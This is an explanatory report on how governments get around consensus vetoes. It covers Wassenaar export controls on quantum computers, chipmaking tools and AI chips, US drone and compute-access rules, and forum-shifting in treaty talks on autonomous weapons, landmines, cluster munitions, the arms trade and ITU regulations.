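Despite SC 27's refusal, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags in November 2018, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee was responsible for that work, so the distrust in SC 27 did not prevent it.

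### The IETF's two decisions on surveillance

In 1999, as engineers were adapting telephone services to the internet, the IETF took up the policy question of whether its protocols should include the wiretapping features that US law required of phone companies. Participants debated it on a public mailing list and at an open meeting that November.

In May 2000, the IETF's leadership published RFC 2804, which said that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards. The reasons were mostly practical. Interception laws differ between countries, and a built-in way to listen adds complexity that attackers can exploit. RFC 2804 took no position on whether wiretapping was right. It encouraged companies that built wiretapping features to publish their designs so that others could find the flaws, and engineers at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, published their design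 in 2004.

The Snowden documents led the IETF to take a stronger position. RFC 7258, published in May 2014 under the title *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, asks designers to make mass surveillance harder where they can. It applies whatever the motive for the surveillance, so protocols should resist a friendly intelligence agency as they would a criminal. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the protocol that secures web traffic, removed an older method of agreeing keys that had let anyone who obtained a server's long-term key decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

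Governments had no vote to block these policies, but their engineers can take part in the IETF's work. Around 2008, an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal to the IETF for a TLS extension. Bernstein and colleagues found that the extension would have made Dual EC easier to exploit. The proposal lapsed without becoming a standard.

Openness does not guarantee careful review either. In the early 1990s SC 27's experts decided that MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, was unfit to standardise. The IETF published it anyway, and it became very widely used, partly because the IETF's version was free to read while ISO charged for its standards. Mitchell, who considers ISO's process far more rigorous than the IETF's, notes that the Flame spyware later exploited MD5's weakness.

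## What have Wassenaar members done since Russia began blocking new controls?

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several proposed additions to Wassenaar's common control lists. Governments that wanted these additions have put them into their own laws in closely matching words. Specialists call these plurilateral controls, meaning matching national rules that like-minded states adopt without a formal decision by the wider body. China similarly kept using WAPI, its wireless security standard, at home after ISO rejected it in 2006.

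### What Russia can block, and what still passes

Members keep their debates confidential, so the evidence of Russia's vetoes comes from other governments and from researchers. The European Commission wrote in the explanatory text to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) that the export control groups had made few changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia". The Commission had an interest in this explanation because it was using the deadlock to justify its own new procedure. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also says, in its yearbook summary *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions.

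Russia can also keep countries out. Montenegro, a NATO member, began its application about ten years ago and says it meets all the formal conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a Balkan news report, cites a document in which Montenegro's government blames Russia for the delay. Russia's embassy did not respond to questions about it. Albania's application is also stuck, but the European Commission has not named the country responsible.

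According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), members adopted new controls in December 2024 on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal alloy powders, which high-performance 3D printers use. They also clarified the dual-use list's entry on coated substrates for chipmaking. Some trade publications therefore overstate the case when they describe the list as frozen. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), for example, describes progress as "effectively stalled" since 2022.

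A year later, members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed survey equipment and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also raised the energy density above which rechargeable batteries need a licence, according to the *Implementation Progress Report 2025* from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The chair reported no new controls for 2025. Members now agree mostly on maintenance, such as adjusting a threshold or dropping an obsolete item, while controls on quantum computers and the newest chipmaking tools had to be adopted outside Wassenaar. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026.

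Members cannot remove Russia from the group without its consent. In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which members would either exclude Russia or carry on without it, according to *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) in the trade journal WorldECR. The article reported an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its analysts thought Russia was unlikely to leave, because membership gives it international status and a veto over proposals that could harm it. They described parallel national controls as the alternative.

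### The American rule of September 2024

The US Commerce Department introduced its version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule that took effect on 6 September 2024. It covers quantum computers and supporting equipment, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printing, and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced chips use. Officials acknowledged in the rule that Wassenaar had not adopted these controls.

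The rule requires a licence to export the items to any country, including close allies. Its licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, removes that requirement for countries whose governments have adopted equivalent technical controls on the same item. A government that copies the American entry therefore gives its own companies easier access to American goods.

Among countries that have not copied an entry, officials apply a presumption of approval to a list of partners, most of them Wassenaar members. They apply a presumption of denial to countries of national security concern and those under a US arms embargo, which include China. They judge applications for all other countries case by case, considering whether the sale might strengthen the military of a country subject to the presumption of denial.

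The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists, for example, which countries could receive 3D printers that make metal parts without a licence. Italy and Britain qualified from the first day, Finland eleven days later and Norway on 1 November. An American manufacturer could then ship a printer to Oslo without a licence. It still needed a licence to ship one to Lisbon, which it could expect to get, and had very little chance of getting one for Shanghai.

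A country could also match only part of an entry. The first version of the table, from September 2024, made Australia and France eligible for only one part of the entry on quantum-related electronics, and Germany for only two. Germany's restriction was gone by November.

The rule also affects foreign employees, since sharing controlled technology with them can count as an export. A general licence let a company's engineers from China or Russia keep working with gate-all-around technology if they already did so, provided the company reported on them each year. New recruits from those countries would need individual licences. For quantum technology, officials extended the general licence to new staff and asked the public what would happen if they withdrew it.

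Officials presented the arrangement as a stopgap. US law requires the government to try to add such items to the relevant multilateral list, so the United States still has to pursue in Vienna the controls that Russia is blocking.

### How the EU changed its common list

The EU had a harder legal problem than the United States. Its one binding list of dual-use goods is Annex I to its export control regulation. The Commission may amend that list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups or by treaty. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which summarised a European Parliament research briefing, the Commission said the EU could not adopt uniform controls independently of those groups, except on surveillance technology. So when Russia blocked an item at Wassenaar,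 it also blocked the usual route to the EU list.

Several EU countries have acted alone by adopting national control lists. They notify the Commission, which publishes the lists, and other member states may then require licences for exports of the same items. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reported the latest compilation in July 2026.

But national lists leave gaps because goods move freely inside the EU. If the Netherlands controls a machine and another member state does not, a dealer could ship it to the other country and export it from there. WorldECR reported that more than half of the member states had extra controls by late 2025, and that the Commission saw a risk of an "incoherent patchwork".

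The Commission got around its legal limit by interpreting it broadly. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. On 8 September the Commission treated these as the commitments that the regulation requires, even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its list.

This reading is strained. A commitment to a group would normally be one the group has adopted, and Cyprus, which made the same promise as the other 26 countries, is not a Wassenaar member. But the regulation refers to commitments that states have "accepted as members", which could include promises they make to one another. Political support mattered as much as the wording. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 15 November 2025.

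According to *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the update also included the changes that Wassenaar had adopted in December 2024. The blocked items mostly appear under new codes whose third character is a 5. The American codes for the equivalent items use a 9 in the same place, so the two lists line up closely:

| Item | US entry, September 2024 | EU entry, November 2025 |
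|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 4A906 | 4A506 |
| Cooling systems for very low temperatures | 3A904 | 3A504 |
| Scanning electron microscopes for chipmaking | 3B903 | 3B503 |
| Equipment for testing chips at very low temperatures | 3B904 | 3B504 |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 3E905 | 3E505 |
| 3D printing equipment | 2B910 | 2B510 |

The EU update also added lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, etching equipment, and the masks used with extreme ultraviolet light. It also added certain advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Britain, which had adopted some of these controls earlier, introduced similar ones on 16 December 2025.

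The Commission updated its export controls again a year later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported on 14 September 2026 that the update combined decisions taken in the international groups during 2025 with "additional commitments" among EU members of Wassenaar. The update added equipment for making and inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time, and more advanced computing chips and assemblies. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a German trade software company, also lists equipment for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium. The update took effect on 20 November 2026.

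### From a blocked proposal to a shared control

A quantum computer is a useful example, because the United States, Britain and the EU now control it although Wassenaar has not listed it. The process has six steps:

1. Governments propose an entry in Wassenaar and discuss its technical details. This gives them a draft in common even if it never passes.
2. Russia withholds its agreement, so the common list stays as it is.
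3. Some governments write the entry into national law, keeping the technical thresholds as close as they can.
4. They recognise one another's controls. The American exception does this by dropping the licence requirement for countries with equivalent rules.
5. In the EU, member states accept the entry together, and the Commission adds it to the common list, which binds all 27 countries.
6. Other governments match it, and exporters see much the same rule in each of them.

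The process took about 14 months from the American rule to the EU list. That isn't slow by the standards of the ordinary procedure, since the changes that all 42 members agreed in December 2024 took 11 months to reach the list, in the same update. But the 14 months don't include the time governments first spent trying to win agreement in Vienna.

Wassenaar remains useful for drafting controls. Without its experts' discussions, each government would have had to write its own definition of a controlled quantum computer, and the definitions would probably have differed more. Russia may gain little from vetoing a given item, but by taking part it can see what other members want to control before they control it.

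### What members lose without a common decision

Wassenaar members outside the plurilateral group, such as India, South Africa and Turkey, are not committed to following its controls, and each may decide whether to control the blocked items. A buyer refused elsewhere may turn to any company in these countries that can make a listed machine. This matters more for metal 3D printers, which companies in many countries sell, than for equipment that only a handful of allied companies can make.

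Wassenaar's reporting rules apply only to goods on its lists, so they do not cover the blocked items either. A government that refuses to sell a blocked item has to find out through separate contacts with its partners whether one of them has approved a similar sale.

The wording of national controls can also diverge. The United States put some of its new controls on chipmaking tools in an existing Wassenaar entry because officials thought a separate entry would confuse exporters, while the EU put its additions under separate codes. Two entries with the same thresholds may also have different rules on exceptions, or on the software and spare parts that go with a machine, so a company that sells from both the United States and the EU has to check each entry.

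The loss may be greatest for countries outside the group that rely on its lists. Wassenaar's head of secretariat told a conference on the arms trade in August 2026 that its lists were "a global standard" that any country could use. Molnár (2026) added in *General Debate Statement* that the group holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. The Wassenaar list does not include quantum computers, so a small government that copies it into law will not control them by doing so. It can copy the American or EU list instead, but that would mean adopting the choices of one group of states, which may be harder to defend at home than a list that Russia, India and the United States have all agreed to.

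Closer agreement would not solve every problem, because Western components still reach Russia through intermediaries, many of them in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to the parliamentary briefing. After one combined overnight strike in October 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that the 549 weapon systems Russia had used contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made parts. A wider control list would stop only some such parts, because many are ordinary electronics that no plausible list could keep out of trade.

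### Drones: when a member loosens the rules alone

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a separate group that limits exports of missiles and drones, also works by consensus. In 2025 its members could not agree on a chair and did not hold a plenary, according to the EEAS. Nine EU countries remain candidates because members have not agreed to admit them.

The United States used its discretion under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to sell more drones. The MTCR's strictest limits cover systems that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of them. These limits were meant for missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but they also cover large drones such as the American Reaper. American officials proposed looser limits for slower drones but could not get the other members to agree.

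In July 2020 the United States instead changed its own policy, announcing that it would treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. The Reaper flies well below that speed, so officials could consider exporting it without a presumption of refusal. The White House argued that the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the regime, including China, a major exporter of armed drones. In September 2025 the United States said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft.

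Members did not amend the MTCR's text on either occasion. Like Wassenaar, the regime leaves each licence to the exporting government, so a member that cannot change a rule can reinterpret it. Critics had reason to worry about the precedent, because other members could read the limits on cruise missiles as generously. The United States answered that a large, slow, reusable drone resembles an aircraft more than a missile, which is true of the Reaper but less obviously true of every future design.

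A government acting alone can loosen a rule, for instance by reinterpreting it, much more easily than it can tighten one. If it tightens a rule and other suppliers don't follow, its companies lose sales and the buyer can still go elsewhere. Loosening a rule brings in sales immediately and gives competitors a reason to do the same. Plurilateral controls therefore need continuous cooperation.

### AI chips and model weights

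For advanced AI chips, the United States has mostly acted alone and then pressed its allies to follow. It first restricted sales of the chips to China in October 2022. Restricting the machines that make them depended on ASML, a Dutch company that is the leading maker of lithography equipment. The Netherlands cooperated with American requests in 2019 and January 2023. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older generations of machines that only ASML makes. The parliamentary briefing linked this step to growing calls for common EU controls, and the Commission argued that the lack of a common position had left individual countries exposed to pressure.

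In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department extended its controls beyond hardware. Its "AI Diffusion Rule" set out a worldwide licensing system for chips and created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Wassenaar has a similar exception for public-domain encryption software.

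The control on weights never had practical effect. Industry and partner governments protested against the rule as a whole, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew most of the rule, including the entry for weights, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires it, and the term does not imply AI beyond human ability.

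The November rule instead covers access to computing power. Under earlier rules, a Chinese company could not buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but it could rent time on them in a data centre abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to a company that is based, or whose parent company is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials consider applications case by case. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

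Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

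At 16-bit precision, common in training, the same limit allows 750,000 trillion operations a second. A customer just below it would need more than four years of running nonstop at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned control on weights. The new limit therefore covers computing capacity far smaller than the largest training runs use. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

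The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. None of the five countries belongs to Wassenaar, so a unanimous decision there would not have bound them. The Commerce Department relies on pressure, and says governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American licensing system.

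The United States can act alone on chips because so much of the supply depends on it. Its rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which include most advanced chips. It has less power over quantum computers and 3D printers, which are easier to get from foreign suppliers, so it offered other governments an incentive to match its controls on them. A state's choice between these approaches thus depends partly on how many countries can make the item, and a dominant supplier today may not remain one. These examples involve hardware, and it is unclear whether either approach would suit AI capabilities themselves.

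China proposed its own AI export controls in October 2026. It has never belonged to Wassenaar, so it did not need the members' consent, and no member has promised to match its rules. A Chinese company that wants to run one of its models on American chips in Malaysia could need a licence from Washington for the chips and another from Beijing for the technology.

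## What happens when a blocked question moves to another forum?

Western governments could get around Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar by writing the missing controls into their own laws. But a government that wants its opponents to give up a weapon too needs them to sign a treaty. If negotiations in one international body fail, supporters of a ban may move the question to another body, or to a new one, to get a different result. Scholars call this forum-shifting. States did it over landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade, and in November 2026 some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons began to argue for doing it again.

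### Autonomous weapons in the CCW

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The parties to the CCW decided in 2013 to discuss such weapons, and Digital Watch lists informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 but made little progress in the next few years.

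In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that states could work on the content before deciding whether the instrument would bind them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

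In den Bosch described the text's contents to a preparatory committee the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of the session. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which the group had been unable to do for years. It confirms that international humanitarian law, the law of war that protects civilians and limits weapons, applies to these weapons. It also requires enough control and human judgement to comply with that law, and lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

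Several supporters of binding rules told the same session that they had given up a lot to reach agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how commanders should exercise judgement and control, and of any treatment of ethics. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement on AI* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, relayed a *Washington Post* investigation that said American and Russian negotiators had removed the safeguards.

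### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The group left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the parties negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.

The CCW Review Conference almost failed to start. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 had lasted 31 minutes because delegates skipped the general debate under a shortened format, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before the Review Conference ended without adopting an agenda. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted any party to be able to stop them (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Its main target was the European Union,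 which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the demand "a prospective veto" over what observers say.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that on the Monday Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda too, so delegates talked informally and without the observers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the mandate then changed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the order of the drafts does not depend on the group's opinion of them.

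| Time | Task in the draft | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty text within two years |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Every operative part in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly codifies existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
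| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" | The presumption soon disappears |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left for later |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions mentioned |

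Under the deal, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Delegates suspected that this was a tactic, but people outside the Russian government cannot easily tell whether it was. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking firm rules gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

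Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively. She had some grounds for her praise, since the 2023 mandate was only to develop elements of an instrument, while the new one is to develop the instrument itself and sets a date. Switzerland, which presided, also called the result a significant step forward. But a state that opposes binding rules can now object twice, once while the group is drafting and again when the parties choose the legal form. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

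### What the governments argued

Russia told the preparatory committee in September that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to decide how. In November it repeated that existing law was enough.

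The United States argued that the group's work was unfinished. Its delegate praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgement, then listed questions the group had not had time to settle, such as how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new legal review. The delegate asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. At the Review Conference, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

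Some governments that were open to a treaty supported the American argument about time. France, for example, would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but wanted experts to do more work on modified systems, testing and accountability. However, American negotiators had reportedly helped to remove some of the detail that the United States later said was missing.

Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle any of the outstanding points, because delegations make concessions only when they are working towards a text that will count. It also warned that without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the majority held that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to ban outright weapons that target people and weapons whose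 effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

The size of that majority depends on the question. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes the coalition's director as saying that only about a dozen oppose one. At the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, while Germany preferred an unspecified "international instrument". Because Russia did most of the visible blocking, several quieter governments did not have to object.

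Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, on 6 November 2025. The resolution's demands were very limited. The text published by the UN calls on the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Unlike the previous year's resolution, it does not order more consultations in New York. Many of the 156 governments were therefore voting to support the CCW talks and would not necessarily vote to replace them.

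Some governments that wanted a treaty also argued against leaving the existing forum. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate and, in the same speech, warned against moving the subject elsewhere. India and South Korea feared competing sets of rules. Russia, whose veto in the existing forum gave it a reason to stay, said that discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive.

### Who can change forums, and when it pays

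John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos describe three kinds of forum-shifting in *Global Business Regulation* (2000). A state may move an agenda to another organisation, pursue it in several at once, or leave an organisation. They see forum-shifting mainly as a strategy of powerful states, above all the United States. Their leading example is intellectual property. In the 1980s developing countries resisted stricter patent and copyright rules in the UN agency responsible for them. The United States and its allies moved the subject to trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in return for stricter rules and threaten to withhold it. The resulting agreement, TRIPS, became a condition of membership of the World Trade Organization in 1995.

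Laurence Helfer, a legal scholar, showed in a 2004 article on "regime shifting" that weaker states can also move a blocked question to another forum. After the WTO adopted TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property, developing countries and campaign groups raised patents in bodies that dealt with biodiversity, plant genetics, public health and human rights. They could rarely overturn the trade rules from there, but they could produce competing norms, gather expert support, and return to the WTO with a stronger case. They did so in 2001, when WTO members affirmed that governments may protect public health.

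The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane widened the idea in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) to cover dissatisfied coalitions that build a rival institution. Germany, Denmark and Spain, for example, promoted a new agency for renewable energy because they thought the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. In Morse and Keohane's account, dissatisfied members first try to change the existing body, and they move when it will not accommodate them and they have a credible alternative. A credible threat to leave can therefore be enough to win concessions.

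Moving a blocked question to another forum changes the decision rule immediately, but it cannot secure the cooperation of states that stay behind. It is therefore most useful when the states that move already control what they need. The United States and the European Union could settle the overlap between GPS and Galileo on their own because they owned the two systems. The governments that adopted matching export controls likewise had most of the relevant technology. In 1982, by contrast, supporters of prior consent for satellite broadcasting won their vote in the General Assembly, but the countries with the satellites carried on as before.

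### Landmines: a treaty for the willing

The CCW's parties revised its landmine protocol in May 1996. They required armies to make anti-personnel mines detectable, and to fit mines scattered from aircraft or artillery with devices that destroy or disable them. Governments and campaigners who wanted a complete ban found this far too weak, and the consensus rule gave them little hope of a stronger agreement.

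In October 1996 Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and about 50 backed the aim of banning anti-personnel mines. At the end of the meeting Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Governments took part on the understanding that the aim was a total ban, so opponents could not join the talks to steer them toward something else. The main drafting conference, in Oslo in September 1997, could decide by a two-thirds majority.

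The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay before key obligations took effect, and a right to withdraw during a war. Delegates refused, and the United States declined to sign. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 states signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in them has almost ended. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. All five accept the weaker mine protocol of the CCW, the original forum, and its rules are still the only treaty rules on these weapons that bind them.

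Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its absence mattered most to its neighbours. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, after Russian forces had laid mines across Ukraine. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. ThePrint linked the withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. About 160 states remain members, but the five that left have the most reason to expect a land war against a country that never accepted the ban, and they judged that keeping it would put them at a disadvantage.

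### Cluster munitions: a compromise in Dublin, a deadlock in Geneva

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. In November 2006, states at the CCW's Third Review Conference in Geneva did not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway announced that it would host talks instead, and the following February 46 states met in Oslo and committed to concluding a treaty. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the text, and 94 signed it that December.

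The Convention on Cluster Munitions accommodates military interests more than the landmine treaty does. Members may take part in operations with allies that use cluster munitions, which mattered to NATO countries fighting alongside the United States. The definition also excludes certain weapons with fewer than ten heavier submunitions, each able to find a single target and disable itself electronically. Britain had hoped to keep part of its stock but agreed to give that up in the final days of the negotiations.

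The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed outside the Dublin treaty, and the CCW kept negotiating a protocol that they might accept. Its 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, which American officials said would cover about two million of their own weapons. Some 50 states, many of them members of the Dublin treaty, opposed the draft because it would have given newer cluster munitions a kind of legal approval. They stopped it under the same consensus rule that had earlier kept them from getting a full ban in the CCW.

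It is hard to say who was right about a partial rule. It would have removed old, unreliable weapons from arsenals that the Dublin treaty did not reach, but it might also have made it easier for governments to justify keeping the rest. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. But more than 100 states remain in the treaty, and its members have destroyed nearly all the stocks they declared.

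### The Arms Trade Treaty: five days from veto to vote

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess weapons exports and to refuse those that they know would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The General Assembly began work on it in 2006 over American opposition. In 2009 the United States agreed to negotiate if the conference worked by consensus. The first attempt ended in July 2012, when American delegates asked for more time, as did Russia and others.

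The UN General Assembly called a final conference on the Arms Trade Treaty for March 2013 and asked the conference's president to report back as soon as it ended, which kept the treaty on the Assembly's agenda whatever the outcome. On 28 March Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

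The consensus negotiations helped the treaty even though they failed. Because negotiators had spent years looking for wording that the United States, the largest exporter, could accept, it voted for the treaty and signed it that September. Getting its support meant weaker rules on ammunition. Supporters could also present the vote as overcoming three isolated objectors, although China, Russia and India were among the states that abstained.

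The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014. The US Senate never approved it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would not join. China joined in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the General Assembly vote. Russia and India remain outside, as do Iran, North Korea and Syria, the three states that blocked the text. Iran and North Korea have since supplied Russia with drones, shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine.

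### Dubai 2012: a split without an exit

Members of an international body can divide over a rule without moving to another organisation, as they did at the ITU's 2012 conference in Dubai. Before delegates met to revise the 1988 telecommunication regulations, the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had said that they would decide by consensus, not by vote. Delegates nevertheless voted to add to the preamble a line proposed by African states on access to telecommunication services.

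The dispute was about much more than that line. Russia, China and many Arab and African governments wanted the treaty to cover network security and spam, and a resolution attached to it gave the ITU a role in discussing the internet. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use such language to justify censorship, and that the ITU would gradually take over work done by engineers and companies elsewhere.

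Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. The 55 that refused included the United States, Japan, India, Australia and nearly all of the EU. The new regulations took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted them, while the others kept to the 1988 text. International calls continued as usual because they depend mostly on commercial contracts and technical standards. The ITU gained no authority over the internet, because the countries with most of the large internet companies had refused to sign and the organisations that ran the internet did not need the treaty.

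When members took up the argument again at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026, fourteen years after Dubai, two versions of the same treaty were still in force.

### Speed against participation

The table compares the four cases. The times run from the invitation or the failure that started each move.

| Case | Move | Time to a new text | Support | Important states outside |
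|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | New treaty process | 14 months to signature | 122 signed | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | New treaty process | 18 months to adoption | 107 adopted it, 94 signed | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Consensus conference to General Assembly | 5 days | 154 voted in favour | Russia, India, Iran, North Korea; later the United States |
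| Telecommunication regulations, 2012 | Vote inside the same conference | 1 day | 89 of 144 signed | United States, Japan, India, most of the EU |

Questions moved fastest when most of the preparation was already done. The General Assembly could act on the arms trade text within five days because negotiators had already written it under consensus rules. Delegates in Dubai also had a finished text, but the majority had not won over the states whose networks and companies it most concerned. For landmines and cluster munitions, governments had to build a new process, and those that joined already broadly agreed on the aim.

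The absence of powerful states weakens some treaties more than others. A landmine ban helps a member that clears its own fields, whatever Russia does, and an exporter that refuses to arm a violent government stops at least its own sale. Such restraint is worth less to a member that expects to fight a state that has kept the weapon, which is why the withdrawals from the landmine ban came from Russia's neighbours.

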